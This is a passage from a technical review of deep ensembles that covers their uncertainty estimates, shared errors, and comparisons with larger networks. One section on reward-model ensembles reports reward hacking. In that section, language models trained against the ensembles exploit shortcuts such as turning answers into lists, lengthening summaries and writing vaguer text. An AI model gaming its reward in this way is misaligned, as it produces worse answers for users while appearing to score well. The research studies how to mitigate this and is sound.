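The last two rows follow *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026). Training computation grows with parameters times examples, so it is 4Pn for both the four members and the network in the last row. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so a network twice as wide has about as many parameters as four members combined.

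Whether an ensemble beats a larger network can depend on which larger network it is compared with. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the combined loss of two language models with 371 million parameters each as 0.5594 nats per byte on recent text. The pair beat a model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of data, which had a loss of 0.5650. It tied with a model with 598 million parameters trained on about a quarter more data, which took the same compute to train as the pair. These were public models saved partway through training, so the comparison is illustrative rather than precise.

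Both the ensemble and the larger network also need proper tuning, because beating a badly tuned network is weak evidence that an ensemble is better. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with many passes over a small body of text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model needed about 30 times that weight decay to do better than the smaller one.

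Averaging lowers confidence, which alone can give an ensemble of overconfident networks a better NLL than one larger network. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction and another to the larger network's prediction, on the same validation data, removes this calibration advantage.

### Why disagreement lowers the Brier score

The Brier score is a squared error, so averaging improves it by exactly the ambiguity, the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. A short derivation shows why. Let $e$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score of a prediction $p$ is then $\lVert p - e\rVert^2$, summed over the classes here instead of averaged. For each member, split the error into two parts:

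$$p^{(m)} - e = \big(p^{(m)} - \bar p\big) + \big(\bar p - e\big)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term contains the average of $p^{(m)} - \bar p$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert p^{(m)} - e\rVert^2}_{\text{average member's score}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - e\rVert^2}_{\text{ensemble's score}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert p^{(m)} - \bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{variance among members}}$$

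The gain from averaging therefore equals the variance among members on every input. The variance does not involve $e$, so the gain is the same whichever class is correct. Suppose two members assign blue probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the answer is blue, they score 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50, and the ensemble scores 0.32. If the answer is red, the members average 0.90 and the ensemble scores 0.72, so the gain is 0.18 in both cases.

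Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, pair this identity with a matching one for uncertainty. (The main text of their paper prints the Brier identity with its sign reversed, but the appendix has the right direction.) They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

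$$U(\bar p) = \text{variance among members} + \text{average member uncertainty}$$

In the example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.48, so the difference is again 0.18. Compared with the members' averages, disagreement lowers the ensemble's error and raises its uncertainty by the same amount.

### Disagreement on familiar and shifted images

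People usually explain why ensembles estimate uncertainty well by saying that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. In 2022 Abe and colleagues tested this explanation with ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For unfamiliar data, they used shifted images from the same classes as the training images. Some were collected by repeating the original procedure (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2), some came from a different source (CINIC-10), and others had artificial blur, fog or noise.

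The variance among members was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty, and the two tend to rise together. So the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the average member was equally uncertain. At each level of uncertainty, the variance in the two groups typically differed by about 1%, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. Mutual information gave the same result. There were exceptions, such as one DenseNet ensemble under the heaviest noise, but they followed no consistent pattern.

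If the match were perfect, a monitor that used the members' average uncertainty would not detect these shifts any better if it also used their disagreement. The variance would still be higher on shifted images, but only because the individual networks' predictions were less certain.

By contrast, when Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5, its epistemic variance was much higher away from the data, between −5 and 0, even at inputs with the same noise level. They therefore advise caution in treating ensemble variance as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric.

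The main limitation is that every shifted image belonged to a known class, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement helps to detect classes absent from the training set, which is the usual task in OOD detection. The result also cannot hold for all inputs, because confident ReLU classifiers may split three to two far from the training data, whereas equally confident members agree on most familiar inputs.

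The long-range El Niño forecasts are a practical counterexample, because disagreement among the ensemble members rose under the shift while the entropy of their individual predictions did not. The 2022 finding is good evidence about moderately shifted photographs, but not about every kind of unfamiliar input.

### Accuracy under shift, and one wider network

An ensemble usually loses less accuracy than its members when images change, but a more accurate single network might too. To check, Abe and colleagues plotted performance on familiar images against performance on shifted ones, using 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The single networks lay close to a line, and the ensembles fell on the same line, whether performance was measured by error, NLL or the Brier score. An ensemble therefore did about as well on shifted images as would be expected of a single network that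 matched it on familiar ones.

The calibration results were less consistent. Ensembles had no special advantage on a measure based on squared calibration errors. The more common expected calibration error had no clear trend to compare against, and ensembles did somewhat better than single networks on CIFAR-10.1.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same design. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.26% for the ensemble and 94.28% for the wide network. Their Brier scores were practically equal, at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they then calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images.

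Measuring both improvements from the same ResNet-18 inflates the correlations between them, since any better model has room to improve on an image that the ResNet-18 handled badly. Even if the scores of all three models were unrelated and equally variable, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The control experiments are more persuasive. When the researchers replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar accuracy, or the wide network with another ensemble, the pattern of improvements did not change significantly.

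By the Brier identity, the variance of the members' predictions on an image equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over the average member. If a wider network improves on the same images, the variance also indicates where more capacity would help. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble diversity estimates this benefit from added capacity.

The experiment matched the wide network and the ensemble on accuracy but not on size. If the "4" in the wide network's name means that every layer is four times as wide as in ResNet-18, it has about sixteen times the parameters of one ensemble member, or four times those of the whole ensemble. So the result does not show that a single network needs fewer resources. The researchers still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

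### When more disagreement makes an ensemble worse

By the identity, making the members disagree more improves the ensemble if their average score stays the same, but forcing disagreement usually makes the members worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured this trade-off in 574 ensembles. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement, which they measured in four ways.

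The effects of rewarding and penalising disagreement depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. Penalising disagreement made 56% of the small-network ensembles worse, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better.

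On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks trained normally reached 71.49% accuracy. Adding a moderate reward for disagreement between the networks lowered accuracy to 71.10%, and a strong reward lowered it to 70.16%. A mild penalty for disagreement gave 71.37%.

Large classifiers are confident and correct on most images, and disagreement on those images can only do harm. Suppose two members both assign the correct class a probability of 0.99. If a reward for disagreement pushes one of them down to 0.79, the variance rises from 0 to 0.02, but the average member's Brier score rises from 0.0002 to 0.0442. The ensemble's Brier score therefore worsens from 0.0002 to 0.0242. The reward would help if it affected only images that the ensemble was about to get wrong, but training cannot target only those images. In the experiments, disagreement increased mostly on images that an ordinary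 ensemble classified correctly.

Abe and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. First, they looked at regression, where disagreement should do less harm because one member can predict too high and another too low. Large regression ensembles did sometimes benefit from the reward for disagreement. Second, they trained classifiers with a loss that discourages extreme confidence, and the reward harmed these classifiers less.

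Combining different architectures can add variety without making an ensemble's members worse. One study formed over a thousand ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions. For a fixed collection of trained networks, it is therefore usually better to combine the most accurate ones than the most varied.

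The main result also appears in language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement in pairs of small models that shared most of their training. Disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' higher losses cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

### Infinitely many members and infinite width

Why might an ensemble and a larger network end up so alike? Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical answer for a simplified model, the random-feature regressor. It is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights keep their random starting values, so that training sets only the output weights $\theta_i$:

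$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x)$$

Each $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ is a random feature, such as a ReLU unit with random weights $\omega_i$. The model is overparameterised, with more features than training examples (D > n), and can fit the data exactly. Many settings of the output weights achieve this exact fit, and training picks the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

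The proof looks at the features' values at a new input. Part of each value is predictable from the same feature's values at the training inputs, by a linear rule that is the same for all features. The rest is a leftover. The prediction of member m splits accordingly:

$$h_m(x) = \underbrace{h_\infty(x)}_{\text{same for every member}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_m(x)}_{\text{from the leftovers}}$$

Here $h_\infty$ is the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. If $\varepsilon_m$ averages to zero over the random features, an infinite ensemble predicts exactly what one infinitely wide model does. For Gaussian features, $\varepsilon_m$ averages to zero because the leftovers have mean zero and are independent of everything at the training inputs. Dern and colleagues state the theorem for a much broader class of features, requiring only that feature values are rarely extreme and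 that the features can fit any labels on the training inputs.

Exact equality needs more than that, as an example shows. Suppose there is one training input with target y, and each random feature is one of two kinds with equal probability. The first kind has the value 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) at the training input and 1.41 at the new input. The second has 1.22 and 0.82. The product of the two values is always 1, and the square of the training value is 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1. The fitted model predicts y times the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares. A model with infinitely many features therefore predicts y. With two features, the sum of the squares is 1, 2 or 3, so the prediction is 2y, y or 0.67y, and an infinite ensemble of two-feature models predicts 1.17y.

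The discrepancy shrinks quickly with width and is about 0.1% in this example with 200 features per member. This fits the experiments by Dern and colleagues, in which the average of 10,000 ReLU models trained on six points was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. So the practical conclusion still holds for wide members, although the equality is only approximate for general features.

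The argument also applies to finite budgets. Averaging M independent members divides the variance of their predictions by M, and giving one model M times as many features divides its variance by about the same factor, so the two designs should have similar errors. On a dataset of California house prices with 12,000 training examples, ensembles of small neural networks did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

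### What the variance measures

If the members' predictions are centred on the infinitely wide model's prediction, their variance is their average squared distance from that prediction. The variance then measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member became much wider. This is the theoretical counterpart of the finding with four ResNets.

For Gaussian features the variance has a simple form:

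$$\text{variance at } x = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - n - 1}$$

The factor $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process at x, and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ measures the complexity of the fitted function and is the same for all inputs. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs just as a Gaussian process would, so in this case its variance is a sensible uncertainty score. The size of the variance is less reliable, because it halves when the number of features goes from 200 to 400, even with the same six training examples.

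With ReLU features, even the ranking can be wrong. In experiments by Dern and colleagues, the ensemble's variance differed clearly from the Gaussian-process uncertainty across the input range. They conclude that ensemble variance in general has no standard Bayesian or frequentist meaning, and they advise against relying on it where safety is at stake.

The result for random-feature models may not hold for real networks. A deep network learns its features, and different ensemble members may learn different ones, so their average could contain something that no single network finds. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. Their result also covers only models with little or no regularisation, since the gap between an ensemble and one larger model can grow in proportion to the penalty on large weights.

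### Language models on limited data

The strongest evidence against the equivalence comes from language models trained many times on the same text. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), tuning the regularisation at each size. They extrapolated that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, while an ensemble of unlimited models with 300 million parameters each would reach 3.34. An ensemble of three of these smaller models already had a loss below 3.43.

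The limit of 3.43 comes from a curve fitted to only four model sizes, but repeating the experiment with three seeds changed the estimated limits by at most 0.02, much less than the gap of 0.09. The comparison also gave the single model an advantage, because the ensemble members used settings tuned for one network. With more passes over the data and less weight decay for each member, the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27.

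Kim and colleagues suggest that text contains many useful features, that one network tends to learn only some of them, and that independent members learn different ones. A random-feature model leaves this out. The heavy weight decay also departs from the theory.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports a similar advantage at equal compute. With 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models beat a single model twice as wide by 0.16 nats per token. Part of this margin may reflect overfitting in the wider model, since larger models reach their best point after fewer passes over the data and all the models were trained equally long.

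Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) directly address the doubt raised by the 2022 paper in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They found that on a fixed dataset, a larger model overfits sooner, while adding ensemble members usually reduces overfitting. Their recipe, which chooses model size, training length and number of members together, kept improving as compute increased, whereas an earlier recipe without ensembles eventually got worse. They also improved the tuning, so not all of the gain of over 0.15 nats comes from ensembling.

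A single larger model still does better than an ensemble when fresh data are plentiful. In most comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the ensemble had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total parameters or training computation. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and many ensembles had the lower loss on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas. The model size at which ensembles would overtake single models on ordinary text is very uncertain. For one family of models, with the data held fixed, estimates range from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

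The same study tested disagreement as an uncertainty score by measuring, for each passage, how far the members' predictions were from those of a much stronger model. In the largest pair of Qwen models, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in this distance, while one model's entropy explained 10%. Disagreement's advantage was smaller in other public model families, and entropy did better in very small models. Disagreement can therefore add information to a single network's confidence. But because the target was the difference from a stronger model, the result also supports the view that disagreement measures what more capacity would change.

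Even when an ensemble and a larger network are equally accurate, the ensemble's members can train separately on hardware that could not hold the larger network, and users can add a member later without retraining the others. Users can also measure how much the members disagree, which they cannot do with a single softmax output. If only the averaged prediction matters, a well-tuned larger network is usually the better first choice when new data are plentiful, and several smaller networks are worth testing when training must reuse the same data many times.

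## When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement measures how far an ensemble's members are from one another, so it cannot reveal an error that they all share. Suppose five members forecast 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 degrees for tomorrow. Their standard deviation is 0.6 degrees whether the temperature turns out to be 25 or 18, but if it is 18, the ensemble's mean forecast is off by 7 degrees.

As with the Brier score, the average member's squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance among members. In the second case, 49.4 = 49 + 0.4. This variance is a lower limit on the average member's squared error, but it doesn't limit the ensemble's squared error. Training more members in the same way averages out the errors that differ by chance but doesn't reduce the error they all share.

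Members can share an error for several reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The architecture may lead every training run to nearly the same function, regularisation may bias every run in the same direction, or all the runs may start from the same pretrained network.

### An architecture that leaves little room to differ

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked things, such as points on a road network or atoms in a molecule. Each layer combines a node's own features with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ordinary deep ensembles of these networks on eight datasets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*

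The clearest failure came on PEMS, where the task is to fill in traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some points. The table compares five graph convolutional networks (GCNs) with a single GCN, a Bayesian GCN, and a Gaussian process that measures similarity along the roads. The constant forecast gives every location the mean and variance of the training speeds.

| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error |
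|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicts speeds better than the constant forecast, but its NLL is far worse because it is overconfident. Its uncertainty is low almost everywhere and sometimes peaks at the measured points, while the Gaussian process becomes less certain away from them. The Bayesian GCN had half the width and an unusually broad prior, so the comparison with it changes several things at once, but it does show that message passing allows some useful uncertainty.

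On the other datasets the ensemble was usually only slightly better than a single network, and on two of them, Chameleon and QM9, its calibration was worse. The last column converts the drop in NLL into the extra probability (or probability density) that the ensemble assigned to the correct answers.

| Dataset | Prediction | One network | Five networks | Extra likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Class of a node | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
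| Tolokers2 | Class of a node | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV | Class of a molecule | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews | Number for a node | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| Chameleon | Number for a node | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13% |
| QM9, 5% sample | Number for a molecule | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |

In the image studies that Vieira and colleagues used for comparison, ensembles gained about 20%. A small gain isn't necessarily a fault, since members should agree when the answer is clear from the data. But on CiteSeer the single network and the ensemble both misclassified 29% of the nodes, and their identical NLL means that the members gave nearly the same probability to the correct class, even on the nodes they got wrong.

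The same pattern appeared in a test under dataset shift, where the researchers trained on nodes whose neighbours are rarely linked to each other and tested on nodes whose neighbours mostly are. The share of variation that the ensemble explained on Artnetviews fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but its likelihood gain over one network stayed below 3% there and below 1% on Tolokers2. If the members had disagreed more on the harder nodes, the gain should have risen.

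In both regression and classification, most of the uncertainty was aleatoric. To see what disagreement among members contributed in the regression tasks, the researchers kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The NLL hardly changed on Artnetviews and QM9, so nearly all of the ensemble's gain had come from its slightly more accurate mean.

The members had not converged to the same weights. Averaging their weights generally produced a network worse than any ordinary member, which suggests that they were in separate basins, like the independently trained image classifiers of Lion and colleagues. Separate basins therefore do not guarantee different predictions.

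Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. Message passing makes the predictions at neighbouring nodes similar, and they measure this with the energy of a prediction, the sum of squared differences across all links:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\text{links }(i,j)} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly and the members' average energy is at most ρ. Then the variance among members, added up over all nodes, obeys

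$$\text{total variance} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest energy of any function that fits the training labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

In a row of three points, the two end points have training values 0 and 2. If a member predicts m at the middle point, its energy is $m^2 + (2-m)^2$. The minimum is 2, at m = 1, and any other prediction adds $\lambda(m-1)^2$, with λ = 2. If the members' average energy is at most 2.5, the variance of their predictions at the middle point is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5. The ensemble's prediction must also lie between 0.5 and 1.5. If the true value is 5, the ensemble is wrong by at least 3.5, though its members still look nearly unanimous.

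The bound does not include the true value, so smooth predictions can be both consistent and wrong. The weak point is the assumption that the energy is low, which existing theory makes plausible for message passing but does not guarantee. The bound also covers only predictions about nodes. It does fit the result on Chameleon, where neighbours often have different values and the ensemble gained most.

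### A bias that every member learns

An ordinary network can also be wrong in the same way every time it is trained. In a position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) divide expected error into noise, bias and variance. Ensemble disagreement captures part of the variance but none of the bias, which is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many datasets and seeds.

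They demonstrate this on a regression problem with one input between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the noise} = x^2$$

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven full waves, and the data have almost no noise. To the right of 0.4, the curve is simple but the data are very noisy. A good model's epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high on the left, and its aleatoric uncertainty should be high on the right.

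The deep ensemble did something else on the left. Regularisation kept its members from following the waves, so they all missed the true curve in a similar way and their disagreement stayed low. Their predicted noise was far too high. The Gaussian loss explains this, because the best predicted variance at an input is the mean squared error there:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

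At x = 0.2, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. If every member fitted a flat line through the middle of the waves, the average squared error would be about 0.5, and each member would estimate a noise standard deviation of about 0.71. The members would agree completely, but their estimate would be roughly eighteen times too large.

The total uncertainty could still be about right in such a case, because the predicted noise covers the missed waves. But a user would wrongly conclude from the split that the labels are noisy and more data would not help, when a less regularised network or more examples on the left would. The network is large enough in principle to represent the curve, so the error comes from training with limited data.

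Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 seeds each, to measure how much predictions vary when both the data and the seed change. The ensemble's members disagreed less than these networks did, as expected, because they differ only in seed. But even the variation across all 200 networks cannot reveal the bias if they all smooth over the same waves. The paper recommends checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

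### Spread that falls while the error grows

The waves were inside the training data, where held-out examples would expose the problem, but simulations of materials often go entirely outside the training data. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained neural network potentials on 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, including graphene, graphite and diamond.

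They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways, using random starts, bootstrap samples, dropout, and copies of one network saved at different times during training. Then they stretched and squeezed each crystal and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. The predictions were good for graphene and graphite near their natural size. For diamond, most of the reference values lay outside a band of one standard deviation, which should contain about two-thirds of them. The predicted energy for diamond also flattened as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen.

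Just outside the training data, the spread of the members' predictions grew, but more slowly than the error. Farther out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, although seeing it in graphene and graphite took a deformation of up to 20%. Having too few networks is not a plausible explanation, since the ensembles had 100 members.

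The activation function may be partly responsible for the overconfidence. These networks use tanh, which levels off for large inputs, so predictions far from the training data may stop responding to further changes. Kurniawan and colleagues found saturated units for strongly compressed graphene, but also for graphene near its natural size, so saturation cannot fully explain the problem. SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data, was also overconfident, and in some cases the spread of its predictions levelled off too.

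A plot of the inputs gave a clearer warning, and making it didn't require the correct energies. The researchers projected the descriptions of the atoms' surroundings onto the two directions that accounted for 98% of the variance in the training data. The stretched and squeezed diamond crystals barely overlapped with the training data, and strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the main clusters.

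Ensembles do not always fail outside their training data. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained 40 small networks to reproduce a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. In both tests outside the training range, the ensemble had a better NLL than dropout, a variational network and a Gaussian process. The target was a noise-free function of two inputs, and the networks received the logarithms of those inputs, so a tenfold jump beyond the data became a step of only 2.3. Having the best NLL of the four methods also does not show that the ensemble's spread matched its errors.

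### Members that start from one pretrained network

Training a large language model from scratch five times is too expensive for most people, so they make an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model with different seeds. Reward models show what this costs. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them, and it learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If the two scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the second answer is

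$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}$$

Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, or have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Shared errors are more damaging when an ensemble is used to pick the highest-scoring of many answers than in ordinary classification. Suppose 64 answers are equally good and each member's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single member then overrates its top-scoring answer by about 2.3 on average. If half of the error variance is common to all members, averaging five of them lowers this to 1.8, and averaging infinitely many lowers it only to about 1.7.

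In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained network, varying only the order of the data and the random initialization of the output layer. They tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. If four members overrate an answer at 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2 and the fifth gives it 0.3, the lowest score is 0.3. If the fifth overrates it too, the lowest score is 1.9.

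Neither cautious score led to overoptimisation with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The final answers were about 30% better than with a single reward model, and about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

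However, a larger "gold" reward model provided the preference labels and also evaluated the results. If the labels had a systematic bias, such as favoring long answers, the evaluation would have counted that bias as correct. The experiment could therefore reveal errors that the five models introduced, but not errors they learned from the labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of the shared starting point directly, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

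The 25 reward models were almost interchangeable on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed about the answers that one of them had picked as best. Models from the same pretraining run as that one rated those answers much more highly than models from other runs did, so they shared some of its errors. The gap was still there at 3 billion parameters.

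The researchers then compared ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds against ensembles of five with different fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often the best of the sampled summaries beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward model at the largest size | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One, on average | 85.3% |
| Five from one pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
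| Five from separate pretraining runs, averaged | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain, as scored by a judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. That judge could therefore share the ensemble's errors. With a differently trained judge, separate pretraining still scored higher on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on best-of-n answers from a helpful assistant.

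Pretraining the members separately did not stop reward hacking. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong. The members had learned the same shortcuts from the same preferences, and changing the pretraining seed does not remove those shortcuts. Training the members on different cross-validation folds would probably not help much either, since a widespread bias is present in every fold.

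Reward models in an ensemble can also appear to disagree when their predictions are the same. The formula above depends only on the difference between two scores, so one member's scores for a prompt could all be 5 points higher than another's without changing any prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

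*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) has the ensemble members share more, with three output layers on top of one network. This reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. But all three layers use the same internal features, so an error in those features can affect every member.

The problem also occurs outside language tasks. Shared pretrained weights may explain why ensembles gained so little in the ImageNet tests by Hofman, Damke and colleagues.

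### Does disagreement shrink in larger networks?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that it does, and starts from a simple piece of arithmetic. Divide a large ensemble into groups and average the predictions within each one. The total mutual information then splits in two:

$$I_{\text{all members}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}$$

As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, and the part of the mutual information that comes from differences between groups approaches zero. Suppose each network has a 0.6 chance of giving blue a probability of 0.99 and a 0.4 chance of giving it 0.01. A very large ensemble of these networks has a mutual information of 0.89 bits. If we average the networks in groups of 100 and compare only the group averages, about 0.007 bits remain, although the individual networks' predictions differ as much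 as before.

Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups of classifiers grew, the mutual information between them on SVHN images collapsed, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined.

A more speculative idea is that a single wide network acts like an ensemble. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, which may average away internal differences before they reach the final prediction. In small networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed the same. Kirsch also reports that splitting a large network into varied sub-networks recovers some of the lost disagreement, but acknowledges that other explanations might fit the results.

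One theoretical argument for the idea is doubtful. Kirsch says infinitely wide networks reach the same function from every random initialization. In the formula that Bobby He and colleagues analysed, such networks still differ by the part of their initial function that training does not remove. They agree completely only if that initial function is negligible. Variance does fall with width in Dern and colleagues' random-feature models, whose output weights start at zero.

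The disagreement score can still be useful when members disagree less. In the MNIST experiment, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly as the networks widened. Scores fell for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but unfamiliar images still generally scored higher. A threshold chosen for a small network would miss too many unfamiliar images on a large one, so it needs to be reset whenever the network size changes.

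Later evidence suggests that network size is only part of the explanation. The networks Vieira and colleagues used on CiteSeer were small, with two layers of 20 units, but they barely disagreed. Large networks can also disagree in useful ways, as the largest Qwen models did in tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues.

### Checks to run on an ensemble

Comparing two members' disagreement rate with their error rate shows how often both must be wrong. If each has error rate e on held-out data, and they give different labels for a share d of the inputs, both are wrong on at least e − d/2 of the inputs. With an error rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 4%, both are wrong on at least 8% of the inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. At least four-fifths of the inputs that one member gets wrong are therefore also wrong for the other.

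Shared errors may come from noisy labels, which no ensemble can predict. One can tell these errors from a shared mistake by comparing average confidence with accuracy on the inputs where all members choose the same class. If 70% of those predictions are right, an average confidence of 0.7 reflects the difficulty of the cases, while 0.95 means that the members share a mistake their probabilities do not reveal.

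In regression, the equivalent is to divide each error by the ensemble's standard deviation and take the root mean square, which should be about 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports 3.05, even on familiar body shapes, for five networks that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of cars. Multiplying the standard deviations by a factor of about 3, fitted on separate cars, brought the coverage of the 95% intervals to 95.4%. A uniform shortfall like this is easy to repair, unlike one that appears only in certain regions, such as the missed waves.

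One check is to measure how both error and disagreement change on inputs known to be unfamiliar. The networks in the car study had trained only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The table shows how these networks did on two other body styles, with growth measured relative to fastbacks.

| Body style | Growth in pressure error | Growth in disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
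| Estate | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.88 |

The ensemble could hardly tell notchbacks from fastbacks, but this did little harm because the error barely grew. Although estates were easy to detect, disagreement rose by only 11% while the error rose by 35%. Disagreement of this kind can trigger a review but can't set the width of an error bar. Rescaling won't fix this, because it multiplies the disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor. The worst result would be a large rise in error with no rise in disagreement, which would mean that the members were extrapolating in the same way.

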